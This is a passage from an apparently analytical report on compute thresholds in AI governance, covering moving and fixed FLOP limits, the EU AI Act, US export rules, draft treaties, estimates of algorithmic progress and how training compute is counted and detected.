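A threshold tied to the largest run rests on the assumption that the most capable models are also among the largest, which was not clearly true in 2025. Each earlier GPT model had been about a hundred times larger than the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5, according to Transformer.

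Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, did not expect another pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. He estimated that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, but it needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers had also found that post-training for reasoning could improve a model about as much as more pre-training, for a tiny fraction of the cost.

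The one-tenth threshold would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP when OpenAI released GPT-5, its new flagship, in August 2025. GPT-5's pre-training compute was below GPT-4.5's 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new model might have escaped supervision.

Public figures for the largest run then did not rise for more than a year. Grok 4 still held Epoch AI's record in September 2026, when the fivefold yearly trend would have put the record at about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Yet Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and a regulator relying on the moving threshold would have seen no reason to change anything.

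### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's export-control office included a moving threshold in an export rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. The rule applied to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send those weights to most foreign recipients, with exceptions for firms from close allies. The aim was to keep the most capable American models from rivals such as China.

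Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. Closed models less powerful than the best available open-weight model were also exempt, because there is little point in guarding a model if a foreign laboratory can download a better one.

Officials would therefore check whether a closed model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and, if so, whether an open-weight model had already been trained with even more. At the time the second check made no difference, since Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, was well below 10^26. If Meta had later published the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, American companies could presumably have exported closed models below that level without a licence.

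Tying the threshold to open models suited an export rule better than tying it to the largest training run, because foreign rivals can use a published model but not a secret one. But it also meant that whichever company released the best open model could loosen the rule, and that company might be Chinese.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. An agency had written the threshold without a vote in Congress, so a new administration could also abandon it without one.

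### Changing the number by official decision

Most laws keep the threshold fixed until someone changes it. In the EU, Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission must consult experts from the member states and then adopt a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. Parliament can block the change with a majority of all its members, and the Council with a qualified majority, but neither can rewrite it.

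At fivefold yearly growth, the largest run would become about 1.5 times bigger in three months and 2.2 times bigger in six. A delay of three or six months matters little for a duty to report and test models. Deciding to act at all takes longer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper from October, still gives 10^25 as the EU's figure, more than two years after legislators adopted it.

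California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Lawmakers would then have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it. The federal FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the compute threshold alone, but not lower it, with a review at least every two years.

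### Changing the number under a treaty

Treaty drafters face a harder version of this problem, because the countries that must agree to a change are rivals. Scher and colleagues try to combine speed with national control. Their draft creates a technical body whose Director-General can change the training limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. At first, the council's only members are the United States and China, and each has a veto.

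Suppose a monitored training run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP produces a much better model than expected. The Director-General could immediately cut the general limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The limit would return to 10^24 FLOP unless the United States and China agreed within a month to keep the lower one.

The council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. Council decisions need consensus, so neither government could dismiss a Director-General alone, but either could block a second term. That might make a Director-General slow to use the emergency power against either government.

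If the two governments deadlocked, the United States could still refuse any run between the proposed limit and the old one, because inspectors from both countries must approve each monitored run. This would be slower and more confrontational than lowering the limit, and China would probably retaliate by refusing American runs.

Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that fewer parties would have to agree to a change. They also suggest that a real treaty might leave the numbers out of its main text. Officials could then adjust a number without asking every country to ratify the treaty again. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons similarly left out the details of inspections, which each country settled separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

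Unlike the emergency power, the yearly review in Miotti and Wasil's treaty puts the compute limit on the agenda even if no government wants to bring it up. But with only a yearly review, the response to a dangerous discovery in February might have to wait until the following January. A treaty could include both, using the yearly review for gradual change and the emergency power for surprises.

Scholefield and her co-authors propose a conditional treaty in which national AI safety institutes revise the threshold. The institutes would have the expertise, but they would have to agree among themselves, and a company would have reason to lobby its own country's institute for a higher threshold.

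### Why a rising line cannot act as a cap

A moving threshold is useful for choosing whom to supervise, but a prohibition needs a different kind of limit. Companies whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the record are usually building models that nobody has used before, so a regulator with limited staff can reasonably start with them.

A ban on training runs larger than one-tenth of the largest to date would stop anyone from setting a new record, so the threshold would never move. A ban on runs more than twice the size of the largest would prevent bigger jumps, but its threshold would rise with each new record, so it would never set a maximum. Ten runs in a row at the limit would make the largest run about a thousand times bigger.

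A rule based on the calendar could at least slow the growth of training runs. If governments let the maximum double each year, runs could become eight times bigger in three years, compared with 125 times at the current pace. Developers would still reach any given size eventually, so the rule would suit a government that wanted time to prepare better than it would suit one that thought a certain size was too dangerous.

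A relative threshold can also stop covering models that are still dangerous. If Astra can carry out serious cyberattacks, that ability will not become harmless when someone trains a model twenty times larger, but a one-tenth threshold would then no longer cover new models of Astra's size. The argument for accepting this is that governments and companies will have learned to protect themselves by then, which may be true for some dangers but not others.

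A treaty meant to prevent a particular danger may need to lower its limit as training methods improve, but consensus rules make this difficult. If the two governments cannot agree on a lower limit, the existing one remains and allows more capable models each year, so a government that wants a looser limit can get it by withholding agreement.

Drafters could reverse the default, so that the limit fell on a set schedule unless both governments agreed to keep it. If they deadlocked, the limit would then become stricter. To match the threefold yearly improvement in methods that Scher and colleagues assume, a ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall by two-thirds a year, reaching their monitoring threshold of 10^22 in a little over four years.

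## How quickly a fixed line loses its meaning

Because methods keep improving, a developer can eventually stay below a compute threshold and still build a model with the abilities that worried the threshold's drafters. How soon this happens depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error margins run from 1.1× to 300× a year.

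### Estimates of the rate

Scher and colleagues took the 3× figure for their treaty from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The paper uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. The study covers only pre-training, and its data end before developers learned to get much more out of post-training.

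A later study arrives at about 6×. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and placed 179 models on it. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed C fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The weak point is the estimate of k, which requires groups of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three groups had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series. The estimate based on Llama 2 gives a yearly factor of 4, and the one based on Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range runs from 1 to 50.

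MIRI published a much higher estimate in December 2025, a month after its team published the draft treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and finds each model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed for that score fell. The median across scores was 16×, and an average using the author's own weights was about 60×. Single scores gave anything from 2× to about 30,000×, so the author settled on an overall estimate of 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

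MIRI measured catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to reproduce a known capability falls. Frontier progress, by contrast, is how much further better methods would take the leading developer on the same compute. Catch-up is usually faster because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's output. Catch-up is the relevant rate for a threshold based on GPT-4. If a threshold is set at a danger point that no model has reached, frontier progress matters until a developer gets there, and catch-up then determines how quickly everyone else follows.

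In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, called the method unreliable because its results vary widely. He also thought it overstated progress, since newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. He blamed the high numbers on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, which used a lot of compute for their ability and so made their successors look efficient, but withdrew the point after the author reran the analysis without them and got 16× and 44×. He agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress.

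The two then made forecasts for the same test. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored just above 65 on the index in September 2025. The author predicted that a year later the least training compute needed to reach 65 would be 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Shah, the sceptic, predicted 3 × 10^23, which is still a 13-fold fall. Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, so checking the forecasts would require scoring new models on the old version.

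Work from 2026 has not narrowed the range much. The Epoch AI review gives a best guess of 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four estimates and stays close to the old figure. Its estimates work out at 2.7× a year for language-model pre-training and 2.5× for image recognition. Researchers produced the lowest of the four by retraining older model designs and measuring the gain from each improvement directly. Epoch AI converts their result to 2.2× a year. Much of the gap between 3× and 10× probably comes from post-training and better data, which the lower estimates mostly leave out.

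### How long a threshold of 10^24 lasts

GPT-4's estimated training compute was 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 21 times the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. If training methods become r times more efficient each year, then after ln 21 / ln r years a run at the threshold will produce a model as capable as one trained with GPT-4's compute and the methods available at the start. The last column repeats the calculation for Grok 4, at 500 times the threshold.

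| Yearly progress | Basis | Years to match GPT-4's compute | Years to match Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | Retraining older designs | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 6× | Combined benchmarks | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 16× | Catch-up, median | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 60× | Catch-up, weighted | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The calculation assumes that progress is steady and equally fast for small and large runs, that the developer has the best methods available, and that equal benchmark scores mean equal ability. It counts time from the date of the methods used to train the model being matched. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the crossing comes at the end of 2025 at the 3× rate and in spring 2024 at the 16× rate.

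In MIRI's data, GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index, and the compute needed to score 20 fell by a factor of about 8.6 a year between March 2023 and July 2025. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would have roughly matched GPT-4 around August 2024, more than a year before the draft treaty appeared.

The assumption about the developer is the least realistic. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs by up to 61× between developers. At 3× a year, that gap equals almost four years of progress. A threshold can therefore be obsolete for one company while it still works for another. A regulator who sees only the compute figure cannot tell the two companies apart.

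### Better models from smaller runs

GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5 in training as a whole, not only in pre-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the Rosetta Stone capability scale, and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The best models improve by about 0.55 a year on that scale, so OpenAI gained about a year's worth of capability in the roughly six months between the two releases in 2025.

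Epoch AI attributes this to reinforcement learning for reasoning, a form of post-training that became effective around September 2024. Before then, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new techniques let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could not readily apply the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because competition with Anthropic left too little time to do the extra testing and gather the extra data.

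Some smaller models also outperform older ones that used as much training compute or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with about the same training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the compute. The newer Qwen model took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so under the MIRI draft's general ban a company could have trained it, subject to inspection, but could not have trained the older one.

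Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that open models able to run on a personal computer trail the leading models so closely that most new capabilities are likely to be widely available within a year. This doesn't mean that people can train such models at home, because training a model takes much more compute than running it.

Training compute and capability can still rise together. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to apply the new post-training methods to larger models. The rough estimate of 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra fits that forecast.

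### What a pre-training figure leaves out

Drafters took most of their reference points from estimates of pre-training compute. When Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, post-training added very little to the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months, after which its growth would have to slow. A threshold that ignores post-training would then miss up to half of the total. Even at 1% of pre-training compute, post-training that saves a tenfold increase in pre-training is worth about two years of ordinary progress at 3× a year.

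Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, saves even more compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT model with about 3% of its training compute. The small model's total excludes the large model's compute unless the law counts it, as Aguirre's definition does. Distillation also weakens a threshold after someone crosses it. Once one company has trained a model at 10^27 FLOP, others can train on its answers and come close to its abilities with much smaller runs.

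Developers can also move computation from training to use. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better when it can write more. Qwen3-30B-A3B costs about as much per token (a word-sized unit of text) as Qwen2.5-72B, but it uses many more tokens, so it is more expensive to run. Part of its apparent efficiency comes from shifting costs to the user, and limits on training compute don't cover them.

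MIRI left the computation used to run a model out of its estimate because it is usually cheap for the tasks that matter most. One study of AI-written cyberattacks found that each successful exploit cost about $24. Shah granted that such costs would hardly deter anyone from a catastrophic task, but thought they mattered for ordinary commercial work. Running costs may make a smaller model a poor deal for a company that uses it for customer service, but they matter little to an attacker who needs it to succeed only once.

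### What this does to each kind of threshold

A reporting threshold set above the largest models can stay uncrossed while capability rises. No model crossed the executive order's 10^26 line from October 2023 until Grok-3 in February 2025. Over that period, the best score on the Rosetta Stone scale rose from GPT-4's 1.60 to at least 2.28, for OpenAI's o1. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3× a year, a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP with the methods of October 2023 took about 4 × 10^24 three years later. At 10× a year, it took 10^23. Nobody trained a model that large in 2023, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that the laws that copied 10^26 still cover the leading companies and miss followers whose models have abilities the order's drafters wanted reported.

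The EU's threshold loses less of its meaning over time, because it is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones. Developers can now train a model as good as GPT-4 with less than 10^25 FLOP, but such a model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold if they match the most advanced ones.

Better training methods shrink the safety margin of a ban set below the frontier. If the MIRI ban began two years after publication, the longest delay that Scher and colleagues imagined, and training efficiency improved 6× a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of 2025 methods, which is close to the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. At 16× a year it would match 2.6 × 10^26, about half the compute used for Grok 4. At 60× it would exceed every run that anyone has estimated. Scher and colleagues believed that the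 models of 2025 were not yet dangerous, so the two lower rates would leave the ban inside the range they considered safe, while the highest would put it beyond that range, where the risk is unknown, before it began.

If training efficiency improves 3× a year, a danger-based limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to drop to 10^26 after about two years to keep marking the same level of danger, or after one year if efficiency improves 10× a year.

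A threshold that rises with the largest training run drifts away from a given level of capability fastest. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third, a model exactly at the threshold one year could be reproduced the next with a fifteenth of the new threshold's compute.

### Banning the research that brings efficiency

Scher and colleagues accept that a compute limit cannot stay effective on its own. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, so does the size of the cluster that inspectors need to find. After three years, the work of the sixteen H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored would take less than one. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3× to 60× a year and predicts that compute-based rules will become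 infeasible if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they wouldn't want governments to try.

They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size could arrive with little warning, and an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

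The draft agreement therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, spreading a training run across small scattered clusters, and improving AI chips and their manufacture. A division of the agreement's technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling would stay legal.

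The list of approved methods for monitored runs connects the research ban to the compute limits, because an unfamiliar method in the submitted code would be evidence that someone had broken the ban. Officials would also interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

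Scher and colleagues' main precedent for restricting research is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person produced it. It is still unsettled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a publication from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be harder to restrict, since its methods are already in textbooks and its researchers work for private companies all over the world. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary.

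Separating general methods from applications would be difficult. A team that found a way to train a medical model with less compute would often have found a way to do the same for a chatbot, and the draft would require officials to decide whether the discovery was a general method or a medical application. The list also applies only above 10^22 FLOP. Below that, nobody checks which methods a developer uses, and researchers can test many ideas. The retraining study that produced the 2.2× figure used runs of no more than 10^18 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the monitoring threshold.

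The draft also leaves a gap for improvements in training data. Epoch AI's review suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner, better-chosen and machine-written data. The methods the draft regulates include data curation and generation, and inspectors could examine the data for any monitored run. But a developer could use an approved filtering technique more carefully every year and get steadily better models without inventing a new technique.

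### Whether progress would slow without large experiments

A compute limit might by itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the retraining study, attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger runs. One was the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM, and the other was a new balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16, and would pass 20,000× at 10^23 if the trend continued. If that is right, part of the measured yearly progress came from growth in the size of runs and would stop when the runs stopped growing.

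*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a model in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability eventually levels off if compute is fixed. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team similarly found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, and a treaty that closed or inspected large clusters would take away much of that compute.

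There are good reasons not to rely on this. The 20,000× figure comes from extrapolating experimental results by five orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI notes that capability kept rising during a recent year in which training compute grew little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* itself suggests that researchers with fixed compute might keep getting better at using small runs, as some university laboratories do now. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where the MIRI draft would still allow training. The draft would also leave today's best models in service, and a developer could use them to generate training data for runs too small for anyone to inspect.

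Even slow progress adds up under an agreement meant to last for decades. If the research ban and the loss of large experiments held improvement to 1.5× a year, half the rate Scher and colleagues assumed without a ban, then after twenty years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of more than 3 × 10^27 FLOP using 2025 methods. To offset this, officials would have to lower the threshold about tenfold every six years, and both the United States and China would have to agree to each cut.

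## Whether anyone can tell which side of a line a training run falls on

Officials who keep a compute threshold up to date still need to know which training runs have crossed it. Even the reference models' training compute is uncertain, since drafters mostly rely on outside estimates of it.

### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute

How Epoch AI estimates training compute depends on what the developer has published. If it knows which chips a developer used and for how long, it can multiply the number of chips by their working speed and the length of the run. It estimated from hardware and training time that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

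If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch can count the operations more directly. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how the parameters should change takes another four, so the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

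For many closed models neither set of facts is public, so Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known, and finds the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. Because older models needed more compute for the same score, Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

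To check this method, Epoch hid the known figures one at a time and tried to estimate them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly putting it above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10^24, the level of the MIRI draft's ban, and the method estimated 4.6 × 10^24.

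An error of that size matters more because many models sit close to the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP. Of the 33 models that Epoch lists at or above that line, 25 have a numerical estimate, and 12 of those lie between 1.0 and 2.2 × 10^25. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch entered it at 1.0 × 10^25 because it outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much.

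The other eight models have no training-compute figure. Epoch included Google's video generator Veo 2, for example, because people preferred its output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because Google had enough chips for a larger run.

Epoch could not rule out 22 further models. For some, the range of plausible training compute includes 10^25 FLOP. For others, Epoch had too little information to make an estimate but suspected a large training run because of the model's ranking or the developer's resources. Outsiders therefore could not classify 40% of the 55 candidates, and they had searched only for models that developers had announced.

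### When the reference model is itself a guess

Any error in one of these estimates carries over to a threshold based on it. Epoch inferred from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of 2.2, the true value is between 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26. A drafter who set a limit at twice the estimate, 1.28 × 10^26, to exempt GPT-4.5 might still have set it below the model's actual training compute.

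The reasoning can also become circular. Drafters use compute as a stand-in for capability. If the compute figure for their reference model is itself estimated from the model's capability, it is only an estimate of what an average developer would have needed to reach the same scores, and it adds no new evidence about how much compute produces that capability.

The method also probably overestimates the compute used to train newer models. Epoch declined to apply it to Gemini 2.0 Pro because training methods had improved since the release of the models on its curves. It also excluded reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on how much computation they use to answer. A drafter who relied on an overestimate would set the limit too high for the capability they had in mind.

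The main laws and treaties mostly rely on better estimates than this, because Epoch had hardware details for GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok-3. Once a law is in force, the accuracy of the original estimate no longer affects who has to comply, because each developer counts its own operations. But outsiders checking whether a company should have reported a model still have to estimate its training compute.

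### What each instrument counts

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU's threshold depends on someone being able to measure or report training compute reliably. The company training the model has the best information, but its total also depends on which operations count under the rules.

A developer might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data, and 1.5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If only pre-training counted, as Heim and Koessler recommend, the model would be below 10^25. The EU AI Act counts all three, so the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the developer has to notify the Commission.

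California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its compute threshold, along with the original training run. Executive Order 14110 had no rule on whether to count them, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), so a company that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning could not have known whether it had crossed the order's threshold.

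The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data does not change any parameters, so on a literal reading the draft does not count that compute, although it restricts the methods.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is unusually specific about number formats. Computers can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and chips work faster with fewer bits. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format and about twice as many in the 8-bit one. The draft counts either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as a full operation, although it is less precise, while a 32-bit operation would presumably count as two. Article 51 of the AI Act refers only to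 "floating point operations", without naming a format. An outsider who knows the chips and the length of a run, but not the format, can misestimate the number of operations by a factor of two from that alone.

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), an annex accepts any estimation method whose overall error is at most 30% of the reported figure. The annex describes a hardware-based approach, which tracks chip use, and an architecture-based one, which calculates operations from the model's design. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used up to 1.17 × 10^25 and still met the accuracy requirement.

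The design-based calculation is straightforward for a model that uses all its parameters on every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of the network for each token. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, has 397 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion per token, so putting the full number into the formula would overstate its training compute about 23-fold. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report for the Commission's research centre, lists such complex architectures among the difficulties of estimating training compute and says standard methods are needed.

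The European Commission's one-third rule for modified models is harder to apply. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original's training compute becomes the model's legal provider, but has to document only its own changes. To calculate that share, the company needs to know how much compute the original developer used, and developers often don't publish that figure.

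Companies also need to estimate a model's compute before training ends, because the EU's two-week notification period begins when they know that the model will cross 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. But its guidelines on counting compute are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### One developer's accounts

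Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, offers a rare public example of this accounting. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how the company took open models from Alibaba's Qwen series and trained them further for professional work. The larger version started from Qwen3.5-397B, and its final training run cost less than $450,000. They report the compute by the EU's hardware-based method:

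C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the average share of that speed the chips achieved. The company used Nvidia B200 chips with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. U ranged from 85% in continued pre-training, where the model trained on long texts, to 35% in the first stage of reinforcement learning, where chips often waited for other parts of the system.

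With these values the total for the larger model is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the chips had run at full speed throughout, it would have been 7.1 × 10^23. Chen and colleagues also mention a uniform utilisation of 30%, which they call conservative and would give about 2.1 × 10^23. Estimates for the same chips running for the same time can therefore differ by more than a factor of three. Assuming low utilisation is conservative for a company that wants to avoid overstating its work, but a regulator worried about missing a large run would assume high utilisation.

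The middle figure is the best supported, but it is also partly an estimate. The company measured utilisation on its smaller model and applied the results to the larger one. Its measurements for reinforcement learning vary widely, at 35% plus or minus 16.5 points in the first stage and 56% plus or minus 19 points in the second. If the larger model used its chips about as well as the smaller one, the total would change by only about 17% even if all the errors went the same way, which is within the Commission's 30% margin. The full-speed figure is 55% too high by this measure and would fall outside that margin.

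Chen and colleagues conclude that their models do not come under the EU's systemic-risk rules, because both totals are far below 10^25 FLOP. The totals cover only the company's own training and leave out the compute Alibaba used to train the original models. If Qwen3.5-397B had taken nearly 10^25 FLOP, the conclusion would depend on whether that compute counted. The result of the one-third test also depends on how much compute Alibaba used. If it had used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of that would be 6.7 × 10^23, which is above the measured total for Thomson but below the full-speed total.

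The MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP per run is much tighter. The larger Thomson model would exceed it by any of these counts, since its continued pre-training alone took 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model is harder to classify. The table adds up the compute for its stages, including the compute used to run other models that graded its answers.

| Training stage, smaller Thomson model | Measured use (FLOP) | Full speed (FLOP) |
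|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 8.3 × 10^22 | 9.8 × 10^22 |
| Learning from preferred answers | 0.07 × 10^22 | 0.1 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 4.3 × 10^22 | 12 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 3.6 × 10^22 | 6.5 × 10^22 |
| Total | 1.6 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^23 |

If each stage is a separate run, every stage is legal by the measured figures, but the first stage of reinforcement learning breaks the limit if officials assume the chips ran at full speed. If all the stages form a single run, the model is over the limit by either count. The draft's definition does not make clear which reading applies. A cumulative total for each model, like the EU's, would remove that ambiguity.

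Inspectors would also have to decide which figure to trust. An inspector who knows only how many chips ran, and for how long, can be sure that the total did not exceed the full-speed figure. To establish the lower figure, the inspector needs the developer's logs or has to rerun part of the work, which several verification proposals would allow. Under a ban, a cautious inspectorate might accept only the full-speed figure, and the larger Thomson model's count toward the limit would then have been about one and a half times its actual operations.

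### How long a cluster needs to reach each line

Everything so far assumes that the authorities know the run exists. Selling a model in Europe reveals that the model exists, so the Commission mainly has to check the company's account of the compute it used. Enforcing a treaty that bans large runs also requires detecting undeclared ones, which depends on whether someone can find the chips.

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its rated speed, which gives about 10^15 useful FLOP/s in the 8-bit format. The table uses that rate for clusters of different sizes. It leaves out memory and networking limits, which would slow the smallest clusters further.

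| Line (FLOP) | 16 chips | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1 week | 28 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 | 10 weeks | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^24 | 2 years | 116 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^25 | 20 years | 3 years | 116 days | 12 days |
| 10^26 | 200 years | 32 years | 3 years | 116 days |
| 10^27 | 2,000 years | 320 years | 32 years | 3 years |

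A ban is easier to enforce when any cluster small enough to escape notice would need years to break it. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites find reliably, would need three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. By then the chips would be old and the resulting model probably out of date. The same cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in under four months and 10^24, the limit in the MIRI draft, in little more than a day. Inspectors would have to find clusters as small as ten chips to make 10^24 as hard to reach in secret as 10^27 is now.

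### Why detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a treaty into three tasks: keeping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go only to monitored data centres, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. They conclude that finding those chips is the first task to become infeasible as the compute needed for a violation falls.

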